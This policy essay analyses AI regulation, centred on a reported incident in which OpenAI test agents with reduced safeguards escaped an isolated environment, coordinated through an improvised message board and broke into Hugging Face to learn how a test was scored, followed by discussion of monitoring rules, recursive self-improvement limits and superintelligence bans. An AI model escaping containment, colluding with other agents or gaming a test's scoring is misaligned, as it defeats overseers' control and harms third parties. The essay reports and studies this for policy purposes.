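Controls on users don't prevent harm that a model causes while its developer is still testing it. In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym on several models. It had reduced their safeguards to measure their full ability and put them in an environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet. Many of the agents got tasks they couldn't solve, some of them impossible, and looked for ways to cheat. They exploited flaws in OpenAI's systems, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face.

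Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the attack at OpenAI's offices. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 joined the attack. The agents seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the test was scored, though OpenAI puts more weight on their search for solutions online. The attack gained them nothing, because they already had answers that the real scorer would have accepted.

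A research model that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of the attack. OpenAI has monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it wasn't running them on these tests. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant this was. OpenAI's security staff detected the activity only on 19 July, about a week after the break-in. The company has since called the incident a "warning shot".

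The outside investigation mostly covered one week of July and left out how OpenAI responded. It relied heavily on AI agents to read the enormous records.

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. The complaint alleges that the company tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its safety. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint says OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, as Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports.

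Bonta wants a court to order changes, make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged violations, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each of two defendants. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, but the ordered changes and lost profits could matter much more.

### Which rule would have covered it

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes loss of control and cyberattacks without human oversight, but the break-in didn't trigger the law's reporting requirement. A state official told legislators in August that it "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Nobody was hurt, the damage wasn't catastrophic, and KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

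Limits on release would not have covered it either. The main model was never going to have outside users, so there was nobody to vet, and the government's 30-day preview applies only before a release.

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier and stricter bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. The bill would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down. An auditor might have noticed that some tests ran without monitors, but a shutdown switch would not have helped until somebody detected the attack.

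OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, now wants SB 53 to cover conduct that could bypass another company's security controls and compromise that company's confidential information, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. This would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but it might not cover the message board that OpenAI noticed in May, which was inside its own systems. A duty to report such near misses would have given the state a reason to ask questions six weeks before the attack.

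A prescriptive rule could go further by regulating the tests themselves. Whenever a developer trained or tested a model above a stated level of hacking ability with its safeguards reduced, the developer would have to isolate the model, monitor it continuously, and stop the run if staff couldn't explain an alarm within a fixed time. OpenAI has already adopted much of this. It requires monitoring when models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools during training or evaluations. After the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

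Isolation alone wouldn't have been enough. OpenAI had tested its isolated environment, but the agents still escaped through flaws nobody knew about. Monitoring looks more promising. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, although it had improved them with hindsight.

Such a rule largely avoids the problem of separability because it restricts how a few developers run hazardous tests and takes no tools away from defenders. The general law that Bonta is using can also apply to the incident, but only after the harm has occurred, and a court may take years to decide what OpenAI should have done.

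### Limited or wide access

The rule on testing leaves open who should get the finished model. Supporters of wide access argue that attackers will soon have something similar. Anthropic gave this as a reason for giving defenders access first, according to Fortune (2026), and OpenAI expects open models to match its own soon. A few hundred organisations can't repair all the world's software in the months before that happens, so other defenders would face the new attacks without the best tools. RANE adds that limits could slow American developers and help their Chinese rivals sell competing models.

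Supporters of strict limits reply that even a few months are valuable, because defenders have to close every flaw that an attacker could use. They add that the patients of a hospital that loses its computers to an attack had no say in the release.

A hypothetical example shows when each side is right. A new model can find 10,000 serious flaws in widely used software. Under a limited release, only vetted users have the model for the first 26 weeks, and they repair 250 flaws a week. Once everyone has it, the whole world repairs 750 a week. The harm depends on how many flaws are open to attackers and for how long, so it is measured in flaw-weeks. A flaw-week is one flaw left open for one week after attackers have the model or one like it.

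| Release | Attackers get the ability | Flaw-weeks of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone at once | Immediately | 67,000 |
| Vetted users first | After 26 weeks | 8,000 |
| Vetted users first | After 4 weeks | 146,000 |

If the limit keeps the model from attackers for the full 26 weeks, it cuts exposure by almost nine-tenths. If attackers get an equally good model after four weeks, the limit more than doubles exposure, because most defenders are still waiting. The two policies result in the same exposure if attackers catch up after about 14 weeks.

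The most useful evidence is therefore how quickly attackers get models as capable as the restricted ones, and how much faster flaws get repaired when more people have the restricted model. Governments could measure how quickly attackers catch up by regularly running the same hacking tests on restricted and open-weight models, though this would miss models that criminals or hostile states kept secret. They could measure the effect on repairs by requiring companies with vetted-access programmes to report how many flaws users had repaired, not just how many they had found. Reports of vetted users who misused the model or let it leak would show whether the restriction was keeping attackers out.

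The example also suggests when the limit should end. Once an open-weight model matches the restricted one, denying other defenders access does more harm than good. A statute could set that test in advance, so that access would widen automatically instead of depending on a company's plans or an official's letter.

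## AI that carries out AI research

The programming skill that makes a model good at breaking into computers also makes it useful for building other models. Engineers at frontier companies already have AI agents do much of the coding and run many of the experiments for each new system. If AI eventually did nearly all of this work, recursive self-improvement would be under way. Companies can reach that point without releasing anything, so limits on release or on users wouldn't apply. A rule would have to cover how companies use their models internally.

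### The feedback loop

Building a frontier model takes engineering, such as writing code and running the training, and research, which means choosing experiments and interpreting the results. An agent that speeds up either kind of work lets developers finish the next model sooner. That model then replaces the agent and, because it works faster or better, speeds up development of the one after it. Meanwhile, people move from writing code to reviewing it, and then to choosing goals. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes this change among the company's staff and calls full recursive self-improvement possible but not inevitable.

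A hypothetical example shows why people fear the loop. Suppose the first new generation takes 12 months to build and each later one takes two-thirds as long as the one before, so the next three take 8, 5.3 and 3.6 months. If outside testers need six months to examine a model, then from the third generation onwards, each model is ready before they have finished testing the previous one. In the year after the second generation, the developer completes three more, while an annual audit like the one in Illinois happens only once. Legislation is even slower, as with New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect about 18 months after legislators passed it.

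In theory, all the later generations would fit into the first 36 months, because 12 + 8 + 5.3 and so on never adds up to more than 36. In practice, experiments and training runs would slow the loop down, because they need chips and time however clever the researcher is. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* nevertheless predicts that innovation will take "literally seconds" instead of months.

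The general principle, which engineers call Amdahl's law, is that the parts of a process that don't speed up limit the speed of the whole. If AI does 80 percent of the work ten times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the whole goes only about 3.6 times as fast. Anthropic already has this problem because AI now writes code faster than its staff can review it. The loop becomes explosive only if AI also takes over the slow parts and each generation still brings large gains as the remaining problems get harder.

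The other fear is that people would lose control of the AI systems this research produces. Today's models occasionally behave in ways their developers didn't intend. Anthropic warns that such faults could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and harder to understand. This could happen even in a fairly slow loop if people stopped checking the work closely.

### Calls for a limit

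In an open letter to governments and AI developers on 14 September 2026, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, called voluntary self-regulation "nowhere near sufficient" and wrote that no company should "decide by itself which risks the world must accept" (Global Issues, *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’*, 2026). He also complained that people are "almost entirely reliant on a small number of powerful companies" (The New Indian Express, *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI*, 2026). He asked the countries that host those companies to require reports of serious incidents, verify what models can do, and make developers examine their effects on human rights.

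Brakel (2026) reports in *We must pressure AI companies* that Türk also wanted countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately, until research has made it safe. Brakel, policy director of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, makes the same demand. He adds that governments should invest in hardware that could verify a future agreement between the United States and China.

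Ten days after Türk's letter, AI Safety Connect and its partners published their statement under the heading "we urge limiting recursive self-improvement". The dangers they list include loss of control, large-scale manipulation and threats to national security.

The *Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace* (July 2026), which is about AI and nuclear weapons, calls for much less. It opposes only "fully-automated" self-improvement "without the means to monitor, and if needed, to halt" it. That wording would allow a company to automate nine-tenths of its research, or all of it if the company could monitor the process and reliably halt it.

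Anthropic wants the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development. It expects it would pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did too. It argues that stopping alone would mostly change who is in the lead, and that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if the least cautious developers caught up. This position commits Anthropic to little while nobody can verify a pause, and warning about the power of its own models is also good publicity. But the company has a strong commercial interest in avoiding limits, which makes its admission of the danger more credible.

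The Future of Life Institute has become more critical of Anthropic. In June it responded to Anthropic's warning about AI self-improvement with *Anthropic warns of AI self-improvement risks, considers a pause* (2026), which referred to "a runaway to superintelligence". In November it published *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026).

### How much of the research AI already does

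By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its products and systems. The typical engineer added eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that AI let them produce about four times as much. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

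AI is weaker at deciding what to do. Anthropic's researchers looked at 129 moments when a person had taken an investigation in an unhelpful direction. They showed models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then compared the model's choice with the person's. The best model of November 2025 beat the person 51 percent of the time, and the best model of April 2026 did so 64 percent. On another 127 moments, when the person had chosen well, the models won only about 20 percent of the time. The models are useful for catching mistakes, but they don't yet match a good researcher's judgement.

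OpenAI has published a more direct measure. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), it estimates that in October its agents, working without help, finished 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Results ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

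Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in October, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of the changes. Its internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. The company attributed the unusually strong results of its latest model to more computing power and to investment in the organisation.

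The following month Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the company, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026). Both statements could be true if progress is getting harder, because AI's help may then be what keeps the pace steady. They may also be based on different definitions of self-improvement.

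### Thresholds in the companies' own frameworks

The companies' safety frameworks also measure automated research in different ways. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 has two levels. A model reaches the lower level if its effect, compared with 2024, is like giving every OpenAI researcher a highly capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches the upper level if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if for several months it brings generations of improvement in a fifth of the time each took in 2024. OpenAI would then halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

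Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, as it stood in 2025, had a lower threshold for a model that could fully replace an entry-level researcher who works remotely. A model would cross the upper threshold if it caused effective training compute, which counts better methods as well as more operations, to grow as much in one year as it normally would in two. Anthropic estimated normal growth at about 35-fold a year, so two years' growth is 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000-fold.

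Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025 set one threshold for AI that had substantially accelerated AI progress beyond historical rates. It set another for AI that could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at a similar cost.

OpenAI's speed test requires progress at about five times the old rate, while Anthropic's requires about twice. A company moving at three times the old rate would cross Anthropic's upper line but stay under OpenAI's, unless its model also counted as a superhuman scientist. Even a single company's threshold can be disputed. METR, for example, disagreed with Anthropic about whether the July models had crossed the early-warning line. These differences and disputes are a good argument for the common threshold that AI Safety Connect wants, but outside experts haven't agreed on one either. The Institute for Security and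 Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* finds "no consensus on what signals should trigger closer monitoring", or a pause.

### Three possible definitions

A legislature could define the restricted activity by the share of tasks AI does unaided, by how much it speeds up progress, or by whether a person approves its work. The table applies one invented threshold of each kind to the companies' figures. Anthropic's figures are from spring 2026, and the other two companies' figures are from October.

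| Definition | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI completes at least 40 percent of tasks unaided | Caught, at 46 percent | Not caught, at about 12 percent of code changes | Caught, at 76 percent of the most open-ended coding tasks |
| AI has at least doubled the pace of progress | Unclear, because success on tasks doesn't measure speed | Not caught, with no significant speed-up | Unclear, because staff only estimated their own output |
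| AI trains a new model without a person's approval | Not caught | Not caught | Not caught |

A threshold based on the share of tasks would cover two of the three companies, but their percentages measure different things. OpenAI counted research tasks that its staff had handed to agents, and Google counted changes to code. Anthropic used a copy of Claude to judge whether a session had succeeded without corrections. The result also depends on which tasks a company includes. OpenAI would be far above the threshold if regulators counted only monitoring training runs, and far below it if they counted only code for serving models. A company could try to avoid the rule by adding harder tasks to its list.

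The speed of research is closer to what people fear than the share of tasks automated, but a high share doesn't prove a large speedup. If OpenAI's agents did 46 percent of all research instantly and gave no help with the rest, research would go about 1.85 times as fast. In reality the agents take some time, but they also help people with other tasks, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

An outsider could instead track what the models can do. Anthropic points out that the length of task AI can reliably complete now doubles about every four months, down from every seven. That is a 1.75-fold acceleration, but the figure doesn't separate the effect of AI's own research from that of additional chips. Officials could also measure a speed-up only after it had happened.

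None of the companies fails the approval test, because people still decide which models to train. Google might fail a stricter version that required a person to approve every code change, because 12 percent of its changes needed nobody to steer or contribute. It would then face the restriction even though it had measured no speed-up.

Approval is still the best basis for a prescriptive rule, because a company knows in advance whether it has asked someone to approve the work. The other two measures are more useful as early warnings that companies must report. But approval alone is weak protection. If each engineer produces eight times as much code and a reviewer has the same hours, the reviewer can spend only an eighth as long on each line. The law would have to specify what the reviewer must see and how much time they must have.

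### Khanna's bill

Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, proposed the strictest federal rule in September 2026 in his Human Control Over AI Act. The known details come from a summary he shared with CNBC before introducing the bill (Stan, 2026, *'Civilizational extinction risk'*). The summary does not say how the bill would define self-improvement, and that definition matters more than anything else in the bill.

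The bill would ban models that recursively improve themselves. It would also ban models that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls without human involvement. Both bans would last until federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves the activity, so the bill combines a moratorium with a licence.

The agency would have broad powers over the frontier companies:

- It would license both the training and the deployment of models, write safety rules and audit the models.
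- It would set standards for isolated test environments and shutdown switches, and regulate the advanced chips that companies use.
- Independent auditors would work inside every frontier company and report directly to the agency.

The bill would impose criminal penalties on employees who disable safeguards, shutdown switches, activity logs or containment systems, and on anyone who knowingly deploys an unauthorised system. Deploying a model that destroys civilian populations would become a crime against humanity. Companies would need extensive liability insurance before a release. The bill also asks the administration to seek enforceable agreements with other countries, and to use targeted export controls to deter China and others from building dangerous AI.

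Khanna's ban on models that rewrite their own shutdown controls would be fairly easy to apply, since few legitimate projects need this and an auditor can look for it in the records. The reach of his ban on self-improving models depends on how "self-improving" is defined. The ban would stop work at every leading company if it included models that write most of the code for their successors, but it would not yet stop anyone if it applied only to models that build their successors entirely alone.

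The criminal penalties could also unintentionally apply to safety testers, who sometimes switch safeguards off to measure a model's full ability, as OpenAI did before the Hugging Face break-in. The summary uses the word "knowingly" for unauthorised deployment but not for disabling safeguards. An engineer running an approved test would need a clear exemption.

Ending the moratorium depends on the agency. If Congress created the agency late or underfunded it, the ban would continue by default, however good the companies' safety research was. People who consider the danger irreversible will probably accept that, but the bill would still need a published test for approval.

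### Limiting speed and requiring reports

A bill in California takes a different approach. On 7 December 2026, state senator Josh Becker and Attorney General Rob Bonta introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which would cap the share of computing power that the largest companies can use for recursive self-improvement. Companies would also have to wait before using a new model internally to train others. The state's emergency services office would adjust the cap and the waiting period every three months, according to The San Francisco Focal's *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). KTVU's *California senator introduces 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) says a package introduced that day includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and emergency shutdown plans.

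The cap has two weaknesses. Someone must decide which experiments count as self-improvement, and the permitted amount grows with the company. Under a 20 percent cap, a company with 100,000 chips could use 20,000 of them for this work. If it doubled its total, it could use 40,000, and the office would have to halve the percentage to keep the amount constant.

The waiting period is easier to defend. In the example of the shrinking generations, a six-month wait would give testers time to finish testing each model before it helped to build another. Developers could keep working with older models in the meantime, so research would slow down without stopping. However, unless the law also requires the model to pass its tests, the company can go ahead as soon as the wait ends, whatever the testers found.

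Becker told reporters that the act would apply to the five fastest-moving labs, without naming them. A fixed number would keep the rule narrow as the industry changed, but to know whether it was covered, a company would have to compare itself with rivals that keep their progress secret. Developers would also have to publish monthly reports on how much computing power they use for safety and how much for advancing capabilities, and independent evaluators would check the reports.

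The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a bill in Congress, would measure automated AI research without restricting it. George Whitesides, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican, introduced it the month after the Hugging Face break-in. According to *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from Whitesides' office, the bill would direct the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to track how well models do AI research on their own. Tests before release would have to cover this ability. Federal evaluators could also ask developers for internal figures, including estimates of work completed without human review, and for an explanation of how they made those estimates.

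This bill would help with the mismatch between companies' figures in the table. However, the right to request data would be part of testing agreements between companies and the government, so a company without an agreement might not have to supply anything.

### Whether a rule can isolate the dangerous work

Opponents can argue that no rule can separate automated AI research from ordinary programming. For example, after a routine upgrade started crashing tens of thousands of Anthropic's training jobs, an engineer asked Claude to investigate. Claude found and fixed the problem in about two hours, which would normally take two or three days. The fix was ordinary maintenance, but it also meant the next model would be ready sooner. *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026), which draws on interviews with 25 AI researchers, reports that leading companies increasingly treat skill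 at programming and AI research as a top priority. A ban on improving that skill would therefore also limit the products their customers want.

The objection is strong against rules that require officials to classify every task, such as California's cap, but much weaker against rules about a few large decisions. A company knows when it starts to train a new frontier model and when it first uses a finished one to work on a successor. A law could require approval or a waiting period at those points and leave daily programming alone. Such a law would not cover gradual gains from better tools between those points, so the reporting duties would still matter.

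A harder objection is that safety researchers need the same tools. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a team of AI agents an open safety problem, how a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers measured how much of the gap each solution closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two people closed about 23 percent of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 combined hours of work, using about $18,000 of computing power. People had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the agents' solution didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models, but a ban on automated research would have prevented the experiment.

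The same skills serve safety research and product development, which makes it hard for a rule to exempt only safety research. In another of Anthropic's tests, models try to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. The average speed-up rose from about 3-fold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. Faster training code helps a safety team and a product team equally. A better exemption would depend on what the research produces. For example, agents could study existing models freely but would need permission to train one more capable than any the company already had. Some safety methods can't be tested without a stronger model, so those projects would have to wait for permission.

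The third difficulty is that outsiders can't easily see how a company uses its models internally. California's SB 53 requires summaries of the risks from internal use, but these don't let the state check how much research the company's AI does. Anthropic notes that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos. A very large run still uses enough electricity for outsiders to notice, but automated research can consist of thousands of small experiments on chips that also run models for customers.

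The obvious reply is to use resident inspectors, and both Khanna's bill and the California bill rely on outside evaluators. Inspectors would have the easiest job under a rule about when a new model may start building others. They could use the company's records to compare the date the model finished training with the date it first worked on a successor, and would not have to judge what counts as research.

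## Bans on superintelligence

A rule against recursive self-improvement would close only one route to superintelligence. A company might get there by training ever larger models, or by a method nobody has thought of yet. Some campaigners and lawmakers therefore want to ban superintelligence itself, however a developer builds it. They have produced a bill in the US Congress, another in the British Parliament and a draft international agreement.

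### The argument for a ban

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence, a short call to prohibit the development of AI that could "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The ban would last until there was strong public support for lifting it and broad scientific consensus that development could proceed safely and controllably. Tens of thousands of people have signed the statement, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues. The statement does not specify who would judge whether either condition had been met.

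Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. They start from the fact that engineers don't write a model's behaviour line by line. Training adjusts billions or trillions of numbers until the model performs well, and nobody can reliably tell from those numbers why it made a particular choice or how it would act in unfamiliar situations. Developers therefore can't directly give a model the goals they want. They still struggle with much easier problems, such as stopping users from tricking models into breaking their rules, or stopping models from cheating on tasks and lying.

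The next step in the argument is that a failure could be irreversible. People can recover from most disasters that AI might cause as a tool, even terrible ones, but a system that permanently disempowered humanity would leave nobody able to correct the mistake. Scher and colleagues think such a system might kill people deliberately, to stop them from building a competitor, or as a side effect of pursuing another goal.

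Nobody can measure the risk, so estimates of it are matters of opinion. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38 percent of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Most respondents put the chance lower, but the argument holds even if the probability is small, since societies spend heavily to prevent nuclear accidents that are far less likely and would kill far fewer people.

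Alex Sobel, the Labour MP behind the British bill, argues for it on national security grounds. He told Parliament that an uncontrolled superintelligence would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres", according to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

Supporters also argue that a ban would preserve most of AI's benefits. Under MIRI's plan, people could keep using today's models, and developers could keep building systems for particular jobs, such as driving cars. This argument depends on the ban's wording, because many of today's most useful products are general models that developers improve every few months.

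### The three texts

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. The ban would be permanent, whereas the October statement would allow superintelligence once scientists knew how to control it. If they learned how, Congress would still have to repeal the law before anyone could build it.

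The bill would also immediately pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Like the condition that ended the gain-of-function pause, this one is procedural and doesn't require anyone to make the systems safer. After the pause, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

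Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, compares the maximum prison term of 20 years with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company could face what Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty". The department would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities from models and the destruction of any superintelligence.

The British bill comes from ControlAI, a campaign group that wants national bans as a first step towards an international one. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* explains that the group wrote the text with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg. Sobel introduced the bill on 8 September. The bill defines superintelligence by power instead of intelligence, and its ban covers any AI system that can seriously damage the country's security because it can overpower, evade or subvert the government, armed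 forces, intelligence services or police.

That definition exempts a highly intelligent system that poses no threat to the state, but nobody can safely test whether a system could defeat the army. The full draft of ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* therefore also restricts three kinds of "precursor". The first is computing power, whose suppliers would have to keep records of their customers. The second is a set of four skills: breaking into computers, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing weapons or other high-risk technology. The third is automated AI research, which the draft bans when AI largely sets the aims or methods and no person has approved them before each important stage.

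Under the draft, inspectors could test a model without its developer watching. The home secretary could order a company to stop an activity for up to six months at a time, even if the company had broken no law. The offences cover only work in the UK, but that would include much of Google DeepMind's work at its London headquarters.

Scher and colleagues' agreement is the most detailed about enforcement. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require officials to approve and monitor any run between 10²² and 10²⁴. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips (which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025), or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. The United States and China would lead the agreement through an executive council.

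| | US bill | UK bill, in ControlAI's draft | MIRI's draft agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main ban | Superintelligence, and systems with any of six "precursor" traits | Systems that could overpower or evade the state; automated AI research | Training above 10²⁴ operations; research towards superintelligence |
| Other limits | Pause on systems at or above 10²⁵ operations, then charters | Compulsory precautions against improving four risky skills | Monitored training above 10²² operations; monitored chips |
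| Heaviest penalty | 20 years in prison; "corporate death penalty" | Life in prison; for companies, £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater | Sanctions on states, then stronger measures to disrupt the work |
| Ending | None for the ban; the pause ends when the department is ready | None | When the danger has passed, possibly after decades |

Neither bill is likely to pass soon. The US bill "faces long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026), though several employees of leading AI companies have endorsed it. In Britain, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support Sobel's bill. The government said it was not the right approach, according to Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence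 ban, No 10 says no* (2026). Parliament scheduled the second reading for 13 November, but bills from individual MPs rarely become law without the government's support.

### Why MIRI would restrict research

The limit of 10²⁴ operations is low. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times as many. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and a limit set too high could be disastrous.

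The agreement also restricts research, because more efficient algorithms would weaken even this limit. At 40 percent of full speed, the 16 chips that anyone could own without monitoring would need about five years to complete 10²⁴ operations. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling by two-thirds each year, two years later the same 16 chips could produce an equally capable model in about 200 days. Scher and colleagues fear that ordinary home computers would eventually be enough, and they consider monitoring those morally unacceptable.

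Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" and that the limits would have to be fairly broad within AI. States would check compliance through intelligence work, whistleblowers and interviews with researchers. They think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. But this monitoring would place those people under suspicion for their expertise. In the United States, the limits would also face the constitutional objections that apply to restrictions on scientific papers.

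### Restricting a combination of abilities

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, proposes a different boundary in his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He argues that AI becomes most dangerous when it is highly autonomous, general and intelligent at once. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins can be very good at its task without being general, and a self-driving car acts by itself but can only drive. Aguirre wants developers to keep building systems that are strong in one or two of these properties.

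Systems strong in all three would need advance approval, and their developers would be liable for harm even if nobody could prove negligence. Aguirre would also cap training at 10²⁷ operations and the computing power used to run a system at 10²⁰ operations a second. The largest training run known to Epoch AI used about half his training limit, so his cap alone would still allow new models like today's, whereas MIRI's would prohibit them.

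His account is clearer than the bills about which kinds of AI would remain legal. But it is harder to use as a legal test because a customer can add autonomy by running an ordinary model in a loop, which is also a problem for the proposed ban on long-term planning agents. The leading models already work as agents for hours, so they arguably have all three properties to some degree. A regulator would have to decide how much of each to allow.

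### The American definition and today's models

Sanders and Casar have described their ban in two ways. Their summary of 3 September covers a system with abilities that "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to have such abilities. According to Stan, the bill introduced later that month covers a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks. Requiring a system to beat humans rather than match them, and in most domains rather than a broad range, makes the ban much narrower.

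Both versions also cover a system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The table compares each part of the definition, and the bill's other restrictions, with results published by companies and evaluators.

| Part of the bill or summary | Published evidence | Are leading models covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Matches people across a broad range of tasks (summary) | Anthropic says models surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws; OpenAI's general models design working proteins | Probably, if "human" means a typical professional |
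| Someone could easily modify it to do so (summary) | OpenAI reduced its models' safeguards to measure their full hacking ability | Makes coverage more likely |
| Beats people in most domains or tasks (bill) | OpenAI's agents finished 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks; Anthropic's models rarely improved on a researcher's good decision | Probably not, but no test covers "most" tasks |
| Could disempower humanity (both) | About 700 OpenAI agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, but security staff detected it | No |
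| Can automate or greatly accelerate AI research (precursor trait) | METR found that progress on well-specified tasks had about doubled in pace at Anthropic, mostly because of AI | Probably |
| Used at least 10²⁵ training operations (pause) | Epoch AI's incomplete public list has 33 such models | Yes |

The answers in the first three rows depend on which humans the system is compared with. A model that writes better legal contracts than the average adult may write worse ones than the average lawyer. Drafters also have to decide how to count tasks. If they give every occupation equal weight, physical jobs could keep a system below the threshold however well it reasons, unless "cognitive" excludes those jobs. If they count tasks people do at a computer, a model could reach the threshold much sooner.

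The people building the models also disagree about how close they are. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The term usually means AI that performs about as well as people across all kinds of intellectual work. If Brockman is right, Astra would fall under the wording in the bill's summary but might not fall under the wording in the bill itself.

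ControlAI has also used more than one definition. Besides the one in Sobel's bill, it supported an amendment that defines superintelligence as systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability", according to its *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. This definition is narrower than anything in the American bill because a system would have to meet all three conditions, but officials might not be able to confirm the third until it was too late.

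### Reason's objection

On 19 November, Del Schlangen argued in the libertarian magazine Reason that the American bill would outlaw AI already in use. His argument concerns the bill's six precursor traits more than its definition of superintelligence. The bill describes these traits as ones that "could lead to" superintelligence, and forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any one of them.

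The first trait is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. When Sanders and Casar announced the bill, they said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers. Schlangen notes that the second ability is also a listed trait. So by the sponsors' own account, leading companies already have banned systems. Schlangen also objects that criminal penalties extend to reckless violations, and that the bill targets what systems could do instead of harm they have done.

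The last objection is weak, because any law meant to prevent an irreversible disaster has to apply before the harm occurs, as explosives licences do. The objection about existing models is much stronger. The ban on possession is especially broad, because someone who had downloaded a capable open-weight model might be committing a crime by keeping it.

Sanders and Casar could reply that they mean to stop today's frontier development, since their bill openly pauses it. But the pause ends once a new department has written its rules, while the ban on precursor traits is permanent. If the department decided that a model that could speed up AI research was safe enough to charter, the ban would apparently still forbid it, so Congress would have to say which provision prevails.

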